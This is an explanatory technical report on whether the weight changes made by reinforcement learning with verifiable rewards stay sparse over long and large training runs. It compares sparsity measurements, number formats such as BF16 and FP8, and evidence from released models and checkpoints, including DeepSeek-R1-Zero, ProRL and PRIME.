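# Whether the weight changes made by reasoning reinforcement learning stay sparse in long and large training runs

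## What reinforcement learning changes in a model, and how the change is measured

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a large language model on its own answers. The model attempts problems that a program can check, such as competition mathematics or coding tasks with unit tests, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make answers like the ones that passed more probable. The weights are the numbers that determine what the model computes, and current models have billions of them. RLVR usually comes late in training, after pretraining on a large body of text and often after supervised fine-tuning on worked examples. The starting model is the model at the beginning of a given reinforcement learning run, whether or not it has already been fine-tuned.

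Research from 2025 suggested that reinforcement learning changes surprisingly little in a model. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that it leaves most of the model's stored weights effectively unchanged. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single direction of change in each weight matrix can reproduce most of the gain in reasoning. Engineers have started to build on both claims. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) describes a method that cuts network traffic by sending only the changed weights from the machine that trains the model to the machines that generate its answers. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (Wei, Zhu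 and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that forecasts the later part of a run from its beginning.

It is an open question whether the claims hold for long runs. Most of the controlled evidence comes from runs of a few hundred steps on models of up to about 8 billion parameters, and a weight that has not changed after 300 steps may still change later. Developers train for much longer. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts the growth in reinforcement learning compute at more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, with a similar jump from xAI's Grok-3 to Grok-4. The answer also bears on a wider dispute over whether RLVR lets a model solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve given enough attempts. The size of a weight change is not enough to establish what the changed model can do,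 although a small change might seem to favour the second view.

### One round of training

Many RLVR runs use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), or a close relative of it. A round begins when the model draws a group of answers to each question in a batch, often 16 per question. A checker scores every answer, say 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. The algorithm then computes each answer's advantage, which is the distance of its score from the group's average in units of the group's standard deviation:

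A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here r_i is the score of answer i and G is the number of answers in the group. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only 1 of 16 is correct, its advantage rises to about 3.87, so a correct answer has more influence on the weights when correct answers are rare. When all the answers to a question get the same score, every advantage is zero and the question contributes no reward signal. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used variant of GRPO from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, discards such questions and keeps sampling until the batch is full of questions with mixed results.

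In the last part of the round, the algorithm changes the weights. It computes a gradient, the direction to move the weights to make the tokens (word fragments) of above-average answers more probable and those of below-average answers less probable. An optimizer, usually a version of Adam, then turns the gradient into a specific change for each weight.

Two devices restrain that change. Clipping removes the benefit of moving a token's probability further once it has shifted by more than a set fraction, commonly 20 percent, from its value when the model generated the answer. A KL penalty lowers the training objective in proportion to the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities are from those of a frozen reference model. *DAPO* omits the penalty on the grounds that a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move well away from its initial behaviour. DeepSeek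 kept a penalty in the run described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), but every 400 steps it replaced the reference model with the latest version of the trained model. Neither recipe therefore penalises the finished model for its distance from the starting model.

### Training steps and optimizer updates

A round produces a large batch of scored answers. Most recipes split this batch into smaller ones and change the weights once for each, and each change is called an optimizer update. "Training step" can mean either a single update or a whole round of several updates.

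Papers define a training step differently, and the difference is large enough to distort comparisons of run length. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly from a pretrained model. Each round drew 8,192 answers and split them into 16 mini-batches of 512. *DeepSeek-R1* counts each update as a step, so its 10,400 steps are 10,400 updates, spread over 650 rounds. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study of where in a model RLVR changes the weights, counts each round as a step and made four updates per round. The longest of its own runs had 320 steps, or 1,280 updates. DeepSeek's run was therefore about 33 times as long in reported steps, about 8 times as long in updates, and about twice as long in rounds. *DeepSeekMath* made only one update per round, so clipping had no effect, because the model had not yet changed from the version that drew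 the answers.

The table lists some of the runs in which researchers tracked the weights, along with two much longer runs for comparison. The first group includes an 800-step run in *AuroraRL* (2026), a system for training over a decentralized network of machines.

| Run | Starting model | Reported length | What the count refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, own main runs | three models, 1.5 to 7 billion parameters | 150 to 320 | rounds of four updates |
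| Miahi and Belilovsky | five models, 0.5 to 7 billion | 400 | optimizer updates |
| Wei and colleagues | three models, 1.5 to 8 billion | 500 | training steps |
| *AuroraRL* | models of 4 and 8 billion | 800 | rounds of sampling |
| Khatri and colleagues, longest run | 8 billion | 7,400 | training steps |
| *DeepSeek-R1*, R1-Zero | DeepSeek-V3 base | 10,400 | optimizer updates |

### Counting the weights that stay the same

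Net update sparsity is the share of weights whose stored value is the same at the end of training as at the start. Mukherjee and colleagues write it as

sparsity(θ⁰, θ¹) = 1 − ‖θ¹ − θ⁰‖₀ / n

where θ⁰ and θ¹ are the lists of all weights before and after training, n is the number of weights, and ‖·‖₀ counts the entries that are not zero. A value of 0.8 means that four weights in five ended where they began. The term describes the change alone; the trained model still has as many non-zero weights as any other. The result also depends on the choice of θ⁰. Anyone who compares a finished model with its pretrained ancestor, when a round of fine-tuning came in between, charges the changes from fine-tuning to reinforcement learning.

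Per-step sparsity is the share of weights whose stored value is the same before and after one optimizer update. Miahi and Belilovsky generalize this to the share of weights that are identical at update t and at update t + k, which is per-step sparsity when k = 1 and net update sparsity when k spans the whole run.

Net sparsity can be low even when per-step sparsity is high. If every update changes the same 1 percent of the weights, net sparsity stays at or above 99 percent however long the run lasts. If each update instead changes a new random 1 percent, about 37 percent of the weights are still untouched after 100 updates, and fewer than one in 20,000 after 1,000 updates. Real runs fall somewhere between these cases, and finding out where requires comparing weights across many updates. Net sparsity also counts a weight as unchanged if it moves and later returns to its old value.

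Measuring either quantity requires a rule for when two values count as the same, and that rule depends on how computers store weights. This kind of training usually uses BF16, a 16-bit format with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the fraction. An implicit leading digit brings the precision to eight significant binary digits. The seven fraction bits give 128 evenly spaced steps between one power of two and the next, so the gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the weight. For a weight between 2^e and 2^(e+1), the gap is 2^(e−7), which is about 0.0078 between 1 and 2 and 0.0625 between 8 and 16.

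Gaps that large would erase most of an optimizer's changes, so training systems commonly keep a second, 32-bit copy of the weights, called the master weights. The optimizer adds its changes to the master weights, and the system rounds them to BF16 whenever the model computes something. The recipe whose cost *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?* (2026) reconstructs uses master weights, with 2,048 sampled answers and four updates in each step. If a weight is 0.5, the next BF16 value above it is about 0.5039, so an update that adds 0.000003 changes the master weight but leaves the BF16 value at 0.5. Such changes can add up over many updates until the BF16 value moves. In the sparsity literature, "unchanged" normally means unchanged in BF16, which is the format of all the models that Mukherjee and colleagues compared and the format models ordinarily use to generate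 answers.

Researchers use two probes to test for a change. Mukherjee and colleagues apply an absolute tolerance: two values count as equal if they differ by no more than 0.00001, a default they take from the software library PyTorch. Zhu and colleagues use a relative test instead. A weight w counts as unchanged with respect to its later value ŵ if

|ŵ − w| ≤ 0.001 × max(|w|, |ŵ|)

Two different BF16 values differ by at least about 0.39 percent of the larger one, except very close to zero. A test with a threshold of 0.1 percent therefore detects every difference and gives the same result as a bit-by-bit comparison.

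The first probe, which uses an absolute tolerance of 0.00001, misses some changes in stored weights. Near a weight of 0.001, neighbouring BF16 values lie about 0.0000076 apart, so a weight can move from 0.0009995 to the next value up, 0.0010071, without exceeding the tolerance. The probe misses larger relative changes in smaller weights. A weight of 0.0001 can grow by nearly a tenth, passing some 20 BF16 values, and still count as unchanged. Above roughly 0.002, the gap between neighbouring values is wider than the tolerance, and the two probes agree.

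For models stored in BF16, an absolute tolerance can only overstate sparsity. The size of the error depends on how many of the model's weights are very small and how far those weights moved. Zhu and colleagues also describe the opposite error, in which the tolerance counts 1,024.001 and 1,024.002 as different although both round to 1,024. This can happen only if the numbers are compared before rounding. Some studies still use thresholds, so a sparsity figure is hard to interpret without knowing how it was measured. For example, *Sparsity Curse* (2026), a study of merging RLVR models, keeps the formula of Mukherjee and colleagues and counts changes against a threshold.

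### Sparse changes and low-rank changes

Most of a model's weights are in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Subtracting a matrix's values before training from its values after training gives the update matrix, ΔW. ΔW is sparse if most of its entries are zero. Its rank, a separate property, is the number of independent directions needed to build its rows.

Sparsity and rank are separate properties, so a finding that RLVR changes few weights doesn't establish whether the change is low-rank, and a finding of low rank doesn't establish whether it is sparse. For example, a 4 by 4 identity matrix is sparse, since 12 of its 16 entries are zero, but it has the highest possible rank, 4, because no row is a combination of the others. A 4 by 4 matrix filled with ones has no zeros, but its rank is 1 because every row repeats the first. The distinction matters in practice because LoRA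 (low-rank adaptation), a popular way to train with fewer resources, freezes the weights and trains a small added matrix of limited rank. This restricts the rank of the change but doesn't make it sparse.

"Rank" itself has three uses in this literature, and two of them go by the name "rank-1". All three rest on singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces in order of size:

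ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0

Each piece is a rank-1 matrix built from two unit vectors u and v, and the number σ gives its size.

Numerical rank is the number of pieces whose size is not zero (in practice, not below a tiny cutoff). Mukherjee and colleagues compute it for each update matrix as a percentage of the maximum possible rank, then average the percentages. Every piece above the cutoff counts equally, however small it is. For example, a diagonal matrix with entries 10, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 has numerical rank 4, although its first piece accounts for about 99.9997% of its squared size.

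The rank-1 part of an update matrix is that first piece alone, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ. Cai and colleagues add only the rank-1 part of each update to the starting model and measure how much of the accuracy gain remains. They first scale it up so that its norm (its overall size) equals that of the full update, which moves the model further along this direction than training did. The test shows whether the direction is enough to produce the gain, but doesn't show that the rest of the update is small. An update can easily have full numerical rank even when its rank-1 part produces nearly all of the accuracy gain.

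Trajectory rank describes a series of checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Wei and colleagues compute each checkpoint's update matrix relative to the starting model, flatten it into one long row, and stack these rows into a new matrix. Trajectory rank is the number of independent directions needed to describe the rows. If training adds the same multiple of the 4-by-4 identity matrix at every step, all the rows are multiples of one another, so the trajectory rank is 1 even though every update matrix has rank 4. Trajectory rank can also be higher than the rank of each update. If the first checkpoint differs from the starting model only in one corner entry of the matrix, and the second only in the opposite corner, each update matrix has rank 1 but the trajectory has rank 2. A low trajectory rank means that the weights move roughly along a straight line, or within a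 plane or other low-dimensional space, but it does not determine the rank of the individual updates.

### What "long" and "large" can mean

The number of optimizer updates is the most direct measure of a training run's length for studying sparsity, because only these updates change the weights. However, the same number of updates could move the weights different distances in different runs, because the learning rate sets the scale of each update. *DeepSeek-R1* gives a learning rate of 0.000003, three times the 0.000001 given in *DAPO*.

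A run can also be long because the model's answers are long. At step 8,200, DeepSeek raised the limit on R1-Zero's answers from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, so each later update could draw on much longer chains of reasoning. Runs also differ in the breadth of their tasks. Khatri and colleagues lengthen their runs mainly by passing repeatedly over the same collection of mathematics problems, and they treat joint training on mathematics and code as another way to scale. Thousands of updates on a wide mixture of tasks test sparsity differently from thousands on one narrow collection, because new kinds of task may require changes to weights that the old ones left unchanged.

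The last two items on the list are model size and total compute, and compute is the least informative about the weights. Khatri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 7,400 steps and a larger one, Llama 4 Scout, for 7,100. The first run took 100,000 GPU-hours and the second about 50,000, so the smaller model used about twice the compute for nearly the same number of steps. (Scout is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token.) Much of the money spent on a modern run pays for things other than weight updates. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning for the larger of two models cost 2.6 million dollars, in a single run across thousands of GPUs, and divides the computation into generating answers, grading them and training. Only training changes the weights, so doubling the grading budget would make a run larger by the usual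 accounting without adding any updates.

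## Comparing released models after short and long training

The simplest way to find out how many weights a reinforcement learning run changed is to download the models from before and after the run, subtract one from the other, and count the zeros. This requires no training, so researchers can study runs they could never afford to repeat. Mukherjee and colleagues compared ten such pairs and found that 68.5 to 96.0 percent of the weights were unchanged. When they applied the same test to three rounds of supervised fine-tuning, only 6 to 15 percent were unchanged.

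The table shows eight of the ten results. The last column is from an appendix where Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the count with a much stricter tolerance, close to an exact comparison of the stored values.

| Released model | Training method | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00001 | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | DPO | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| Tulu 3 70B | DPO | 95.2% | 87.6% |
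| Eurus 7B | KTO | 96.0% | 71.8% |
| Mistral 7B (ORPO beta) | ORPO | 76.9% | 73.2% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | PPO | 80.8% | 52.5% |
| Eurus-2 7B | PRIME | 77.0% | 75.3% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | GRPO | 68.5% | 68.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | GRPO | 86.0% | not reported |

Half of these models were trained with DPO, KTO or ORPO, which use a fixed set of answers already marked as better or worse. The other four were trained with algorithms that sample new answers during training. These include GRPO, PPO (the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies) and PRIME (which adds rewards for individual reasoning steps). Sparsity in these four models ranges from 68.5 to 86.0 percent. The highest published figure, 96.0 percent, is for a KTO model and drops to 71.8 percent under the strict tolerance.

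The strict count lowers DeepSeekMath's result by only 0.4 percentage points but Math-Shepherd's by 28. Across the seven models with both figures, the share of unchanged weights falls from 68.5–96.0 percent to 52.5–87.6 percent. Reinforcement learning still leaves more weights unchanged than the three fine-tuning runs did, but only about half in the least sparse case. The correction varies too much between models to guess its size for R1-Zero, which is missing from the appendix.

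### DeepSeek-R1-Zero as evidence about long training

Mukherjee and colleagues base their view of long training mainly on R1-Zero. By their count, it trained for more than 8,000 steps, over 20 times as many as the PRIME model, yet its sparsity was higher (86.0 percent against 77.0). They conjecture that additional training lowers sparsity mostly early in a run. They acknowledge that all the models they studied, including R1-Zero, could be severely undertrained, but consider this less likely.

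The run was certainly long. *DeepSeek-R1* reports 10,400 updates in its text, more than the figure Mukherjee and colleagues read off a graph. The comparison with PRIME is less certain, because those updates were grouped into only about 650 rounds. If each PRIME step is a round, the run was only a few times as long as PRIME's, rather than 20 times.

DeepSeek's other training settings make it more surprising that 86.0 percent of the weights were unchanged. Its learning rate of 0.000003 was six times the rate that Mukherjee and colleagues used when they trained a PRIME model themselves, and larger updates should change more weights. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model every 400 updates, so the KL penalty did little to keep the model close to its starting model, DeepSeek-V3 Base.

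The main weakness of the measurement is the number format of the released files. Mukherjee and colleagues write that all their models use BF16. But DeepSeek tags R1-Zero on Hugging Face as FP8, an 8-bit format, and according to its model card for V3 Base, it provides only FP8 weights, with a script to convert them to BF16. Conversion can't restore the precision lost in rounding to 8 bits. Unless Mukherjee and colleagues had access to unpublished files, they compared weights that DeepSeek had already rounded much more coarsely than any others in their table.

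DeepSeek's FP8 format has four exponent bits and three fraction bits, according to *Primers • DeepSeek V3*, a technical guide to the model. Three fraction bits give 8 steps between one power of two and the next, compared with 128 in BF16. The gap between neighbouring FP8 values is therefore 16 times as large, at 6 to 12.5 percent of the weight's size, so a change has to be correspondingly larger before it is likely to show up in the stored value.

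Comparing FP8 files could make a dense update look sparse. For a weight of 0.02, the next BF16 value is about 0.00012 away, while the next FP8 value is 0.00125 to 0.0025 away, depending on how the format scales that part of the matrix. Suppose training moves every weight of this size by 0.0003. At DeepSeek's learning rate, Adam would move a weight about that far in 100 updates if they all went in the same direction, and the run had 10,400 updates. In BF16, all of these weights would change, so sparsity would be zero. In FP8, a weight would change only if it crossed the midpoint between two neighbouring values. Between 12 and 24 percent would do so, and the measured sparsity would be 76 to 88 percent.

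R1-Zero's 86.0 percent falls inside that range, but a run in which 14 percent of the weights moved a long way and the rest stayed exactly where they were would give the same result. The 8-bit files are therefore not enough to tell whether nearly all of the weights moved or only 14 percent did, so they can't settle whether long training spreads changes through the whole model.

FP8 can also raise the count of changed weights. The format covers a narrow range of sizes, so DeepSeek's *README WEIGHTS* specifies a scaling factor for each block of 128 by 128 weights. Software usually sets this factor from the largest weight in the block, so a change to that weight can shift all 16,384 restored values, even where the 8-bit codes are identical. Mukherjee and colleagues don't describe how they handled the format. If they applied the factors, their result of 86.0 percent implies that the factors barely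 moved in most blocks, which would be modest evidence that the largest weights barely moved either. If they compared only the codes, the result doesn't provide that evidence.

R1-Zero's figure should therefore count for very little as evidence for or against an effect of training length. DeepSeek could settle the matter by publishing BF16 or 32-bit weights from before and after the run. Its better-known model, R1, can't be used instead, because DeepSeek trained it in alternating stages of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and comparing it with the base model would mix the effects of both.

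### Five runs from the same starting model

Zhu and colleagues offer a better comparison, using five models that all began as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned to reason like a much larger one. They used the BF16-aware test, which counts every change in a stored value. *Sparsity Curse* uses a looser tolerance of 0.00001 and reports figures for two of these models and two others with the same starting point.

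| Trained model | Algorithm | Training tasks | Unchanged, BF16-aware test | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | GRPO | mathematics | 53.8% | 77.4% |
| Archer-Code | GRPO | code | 52.5% | – |
| DeepCoder | GRPO | code | 45.5% | 70.3% |
| ProRL | GRPO | mixed | 38.4% | – |
| ProRL-v2 | REINFORCE++ | mixed | 36.3% | – |
| E1-Math | GRPO | mathematics | – | 75.7% |
| RLinf-math | GRPO | mathematics | – | 70.9% |

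ProRL, Nvidia's experiment in prolonged reinforcement learning, is Zhu and colleagues' main example of a long run. They describe it as more than 3,000 steps on a mixture of mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following. Both of its versions ended with over 60 percent of their stored weights changed. The claim that reinforcement learning leaves most weights untouched is therefore false for these models and, by a smaller margin, for DeepCoder.

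The changes are still less widespread than those from fine-tuning in the same family. When DeepSeek fine-tuned the original Qwen model to produce this starting model, only 2.8 percent of the weights kept their values. Zhu and colleagues found that 0.6 percent and 18.8 percent did so in two other fine-tuned models. Even a long run of reinforcement learning therefore appears to change far fewer weights than fine-tuning often does, although these comparisons don't control for the number or size of the updates.

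Zhu and colleagues don't give enough information to read the table as a series from short runs to long ones. They state a length only for ProRL, so DeepScaleR's position at the top is no evidence that its run was short. They also don't list the number of optimizer updates or the learning rate for any of the five models. The missing learning rates are especially important because Zhu and colleagues found in a separate test that raising the learning rate made most of the apparent sparsity disappear. Two runs with the same number of updates could differ as much as DeepScaleR and ProRL do if one team used a higher learning rate.

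The two coding models, Archer-Code and DeepCoder, give a rough idea of how much such differences matter. They share a starting model, an algorithm and a type of task, yet their sparsity differs by 7.0 points, about as much as the 7.1 points between DeepCoder and ProRL. Whatever causes the gap between the two coding models could therefore account for nearly all of the gap between DeepCoder and the long ProRL run. ProRL and DeepScaleR differ by 15.4 points, but ProRL also trained on a much wider range of tasks, which could change more weights even in a run of the same length. ProRL and ProRL-v2 also use different algorithms, and their sparsity differs by only 2.1 points.

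If the run lengths were comparable, they would show whether later training keeps changing new weights or mostly changes the same ones again. Suppose each further stretch of training changed a random set of weights, regardless of which ones had changed before. DeepScaleR's run left 53.8 percent of weights unchanged, so a run 1.5 times as long would leave about 38 percent, which is ProRL's level. If ProRL made many more updates than that at a similar learning rate, its later training must have mostly changed weights that had already changed, and sparsity would fall more and more slowly as a run goes on. If ProRL's run was only about 1.5 times as long, the data would fit random changes, and a run several times longer would leave almost no weights unchanged.

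Zhu and colleagues have some evidence that the changes do not spread purely at random. They compared every pair of the five models in one block of the network. Of the weights changed in either model, an average of 55 to 60 percent were changed in both, depending on the matrix. Chance alone would have produced 37 to 47 percent. Different runs therefore tend to change the same weights, but the tendency is moderate. Two of the five models are versions of the same project, which may raise the average.

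### How the choice of test changes the answer

DeepScaleR and DeepCoder appear in both measurement columns, so they show how the tolerance affects the result for a single model. Under the BF16-aware test, 53.8 percent of DeepScaleR's weights are unchanged, compared with 77.4 percent under the 0.00001 tolerance. For DeepCoder, the figures are 45.5 and 70.3 percent. If both teams compared the same files, the looser test missed 51 percent of the weights whose stored values had changed in DeepScaleR and 46 percent in DeepCoder.

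The overlooked changes must be in weights smaller than about 0.002, where the two tests can disagree. A change of less than 0.00001 can be large relative to such a weight, though one could argue that it is still too small to matter and can be left out. Neither count measures how much any weight contributes to the model's behaviour, but the BF16-aware test is the right one for the narrower question of whether the stored weights stay the same.

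Mixing the two tests would greatly exaggerate the effect of training duration. With the BF16-aware test for both models, the share of changed weights rises by a third, from 46 percent in DeepScaleR to 62 percent in ProRL. With DeepScaleR's figure from *Sparsity Curse* and ProRL's from Zhu and colleagues, it almost triples, from 23 to 62 percent. A reader could also wrongly conclude that sparsity settles at a common level in the high seventies, because DeepScaleR's 77.4 percent of unchanged weights is almost identical to the 77.0 percent that Mukherjee and colleagues report for PRIME. By an almost exact comparison, the figures are 53.8 percent for DeepScaleR and 75.3 percent for PRIME.

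The looser tolerance also blurs the contrast with fine-tuning. *Sparsity Curse* lists a fine-tuned mathematics model, MiniMath, with 60.4 percent of its weights unchanged, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained with a reinforcement learning method called GPG with only 46.5 percent. Mukherjee and colleagues had already reported that fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers can leave about 90 percent of the weights unchanged. The label on the training method is thus a poor predictor of sparsity by itself. (For the fine-tuning that produced the starting model, *Sparsity Curse* gives 2.8 percent, exactly the figure in Zhu and colleagues, whereas its other figures for models from that starting point have two decimal places. It may have copied this one rather than measured it again.)

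### Model size, architecture and starting model

The highest sparsity that Zhu and colleagues report is 91.7 percent, for UloRL, a model trained from Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics with very long answers. This result appears to be the best evidence that large-scale training stays sparse, because UloRL is far bigger than ProRL and its long answers make each round of training take a lot of compute.

Longer answers don't add any optimizer updates. UloRL is also a mixture-of-experts model. It has about 30 billion weights, most of them in separate groups called experts. A router sends each token to a few experts, so only about 3 billion weights are active at a time. An expert's weights are trained only on the tokens sent to it. If the mathematics problems rarely use some experts, those experts may contribute many unchanged weights for a reason unrelated to reinforcement learning itself. Counting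 unchanged weights separately in frequently and rarely used experts would show how much of the 91.7 percent this explains. R1-Zero is also a mixture-of-experts model, so the two largest reasoning models in these comparisons share this complication.

Model size alone has no consistent effect on sparsity. Mukherjee and colleagues observed that larger models in the same family tend to be sparser. The two Tulu models fit this pattern even under the strict tolerance, with 76.0 percent of weights unchanged at 8 billion parameters and 87.6 percent at 70 billion. Zhu and colleagues' data contain counterexamples. GRPO training on mathematics left 79.9 percent of weights unchanged in the Qwen3 base model with 8 billion parameters and 68.3 percent in the one with 14 billion. The Polaris project trained two models on mathematics with the DAPO algorithm, which left 79.3 percent of weights unchanged at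 4 billion parameters and 61.7 percent at 7 billion.

The Polaris models are a reason for caution about the ProRL comparison. Their shares of unchanged weights differ by 17.6 points, more than those of DeepScaleR and ProRL, although the same project trained both Polaris models with the same algorithm on the same kind of task. Besides size, they differ in their starting models. The smaller one began as Qwen3-4B and the larger as a distilled model from the same series as ProRL's starting model. Three runs with 8 billion parameters also suggest that the starting model matters. Two of them started from Qwen3-8B-Base and left 79.9 and 79.7 percent of weights unchanged, despite using different algorithms. The third, Klear-Reasoner, had gone through supervised fine-tuning first, and its reinforcement learning left 69.5 percent unchanged. Run length could still explain part of any of these differences,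 since Zhu and colleagues don't report it for the released models.

ProRL's sparsity of 36 to 38 percent shows that long reinforcement learning does not always leave most stored weights unchanged. The figure is less useful for estimating typical sparsity, and it is not a forecast for larger models, because it comes from a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model and the other runs from that starting model already had low sparsity. A long run from Qwen3-8B-Base might end with far higher sparsity.

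*PRISM* (2026), a study of the training stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, reports that reinforcement learning left more than 93 percent of parameters unchanged. One of its models combines the usual attention layers with Mamba layers, which process sequences by a different mechanism, and sparsity was nearly the same in both kinds of layer, at 93.5 and 93.9 percent. However, *PRISM* counts a change only if it reaches 1 percent. Moving a weight to the next BF16 value changes it by less than 0.8 percent, so no single-step change would count. The figures can be compared with those for the earlier training stage, which altered more than 90 percent of parameters by the same standard, but they can't be set beside the 38.4 percent for ProRL to extend the comparison to other architectures.

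### The limits of comparing end points

Comparing two checkpoints doesn't show how sparsity changed between them. ProRL might have reached its final sparsity of 38.4 percent within a few hundred steps and stayed there for thousands, or its sparsity might still have been falling steadily when training stopped. These two cases lead to very different expectations for a run ten times as long. Distinguishing them requires intermediate checkpoints, such as those of PRIME, where Mukherjee and colleagues saw sparsity decline and then begin to level off.

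Released models are also a selected group. Developers usually publish a checkpoint because it performs well, and they tend to stop or restart runs that go wrong. If unstable runs change more weights, the changes in released models will look sparser than those from reinforcement learning in general. The opposite bias is also possible, since a team that wants a striking result may train more aggressively than usual and so change more weights.

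Comparing the starting and final weights of released models also doesn't show why their sparsity differs. In *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026) list explanations from earlier work, including how close the training data is to the model's own output, the geometry of the pretrained weights, numerical precision and the choice of optimizer. At least some of these factors differ between released models. A convincing test of training length would hold them fixed and vary only the number of updates.

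Outsiders can't make even the crude comparison for the largest runs, because it requires the weights from before and after the reinforcement learning stage, in the same format and with enough precision to show small changes. OpenAI has published neither set for o3, and other companies also keep the weights of their leading closed models private. Researchers at these companies could count the changed weights in an afternoon and publish the percentage without revealing the weights. Until one of the companies does, anyone estimating sparsity at the scale of frontier training will have to extrapolate from much smaller open models.

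## Following the weights through a single training run

A developer who saves copies of a model during training can compute net sparsity for each copy and see whether sparsity is still falling when the run ends. Few researchers have done this for reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, and the longest such run whose length is clearly stated stopped at 1,280 optimizer updates. Engineers who build training systems have instead measured the share of weights that change from one update to the next, on models of up to 671 billion parameters.

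### PRIME's fall towards 80 percent

Mukherjee and colleagues followed a run of PRIME through 21 checkpoints. They compared each checkpoint with the starting model, to measure net sparsity, and with the checkpoint before it. Net sparsity fell during training, then showed signs of settling at around 80 percent. They concluded that a large share of the weights would stay the same even in prolonged training.

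Mukherjee and colleagues don't state the run's length, but their comparison with R1-Zero implies that it was fairly short, at fewer than 400 steps. At the same tolerance, the weight changes in the released PRIME model are 77.0 percent sparse, slightly below the plateau. The released model may come from a different run, or sparsity may have kept falling after the steps they plotted.

The checkpoints also show what happened to individual weights along the way. Mukherjee and colleagues sort them into three groups:

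- 72 percent never changed.
- 8 percent changed at some point but ended where they began, because later updates cancelled earlier ones.
- 20 percent were different at the end. These form what they call the subnetwork.

Net sparsity is therefore 80 percent, although only 72 percent of the weights kept their starting values throughout.

The 72 percent are the weights with no visible change at any saved checkpoint, so "never changed" is too strong. A weight would also be counted if it moved and returned between two checkpoints, or if it moved by less than the tolerance. Miahi and Belilovsky found in their own runs that about 99 percent of weights receive a non-zero gradient at every step. If PRIME was similar, nearly all of its weights received gradients too, and most of the resulting updates were too small to show in BF16.

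Comparing neighbouring checkpoints helps explain the plateau. On average, 7 percent of the weights changed between one checkpoint and the next. Over 20 intervals, that adds up to 140 changes per 100 weights, but only 28 of every 100 weights ever changed, so those weights changed in about five intervals each, on average. If each interval had changed a random 7 percent, about 77 percent of the weights would have changed at least once. PRIME kept changing the same weights, so net sparsity could level off while training continued to alter the model.

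Mukherjee and colleagues offer a further sign that the set of changed weights was settling. The share of the model's weights that had changed but lay outside the final subnetwork rose early in the run and then declined steadily. Some of that decline may result from how the share was measured. If they compared each checkpoint with the starting model, the weights changed at the last checkpoint are the final subnetwork by definition, so the share outside it must reach zero there, however the weights would have changed with more training.

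The share of changed weights can also still be growing when its curve looks flat over a few hundred steps. Suppose the share grows by 4 percentage points each time a run doubles in length, and reaches 20 percent at step 400. It would rise by less than one point over the last 50 of those steps, which looks like a plateau on a graph, but it would reach 40 percent by step 12,800. PRIME's curve is too short to rule out this kind of slow growth.

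Slow growth would undermine the conjecture that training length matters mainly early in a run. Mukherjee and colleagues doubt that the other possibility, that their models were severely undertrained, matters in practice, because the reinforcement learning literature warns against overtraining. The work they cite is from 2019 and concerns deep Q-learning, an older method that doesn't involve language models. Developers of reasoning models do train for thousands of steps, so the possibility that Mukherjee and colleagues set aside is now relevant to long runs.

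### More changed weights in the same places

Zhu and colleagues tracked where the changes fall within a weight matrix over their 1,280-update run. The run trained the DeepSeek distilled model on mathematics, with a constant learning rate of 0.000001 and no KL penalty. They compared checkpoints at 240, 720 and 1,200 updates with the starting model, and computed the share of weights that had changed in each row and each column of a matrix.

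They report results for one attention block, a part of the network that lets each token draw on information from earlier ones. Some rows of the block's query matrix had far more changed weights than other rows, and some columns of its output matrix had far more than other columns. This pattern was already present at 240 updates. The same rows and columns stayed high or low at all three checkpoints, and later training reinforced the pattern as the overall share of changed weights grew.

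Zhu and colleagues treat this as evidence of a stable bias in where reinforcement learning changes a model. The growth matters at least as much for the question of long training, because changes were still spreading late in a run of over a thousand updates at a learning rate typical of the field. Zhu and colleagues plot the growth for only one block and give no overall density, so their results don't show whether the spread was slowing down.

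A stable pattern puts no limit on how many weights eventually change. If one row has 30 percent of its weights changed after 240 updates and another has 10 percent, and those figures later rise to 60 and 20 percent, the ratio between the rows is still 3 to 1, but the number of changed weights has doubled. As the first row ran out of unchanged weights, the second would start to catch up. Growth like this would keep the same pattern for a long time and still end with most of the matrix changed.

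*Sparsity Curse* reports a similar decline under a different algorithm, PPO. It uses checkpoints from the EvolLM collection of language models to follow one model with 1 billion parameters and one with 4 billion through reinforcement learning. Net sparsity fell gradually in both, while accuracy went up and down. Its discussion of these runs doesn't give their length in updates, so they are hard to compare with PRIME or the run by Zhu and colleagues.

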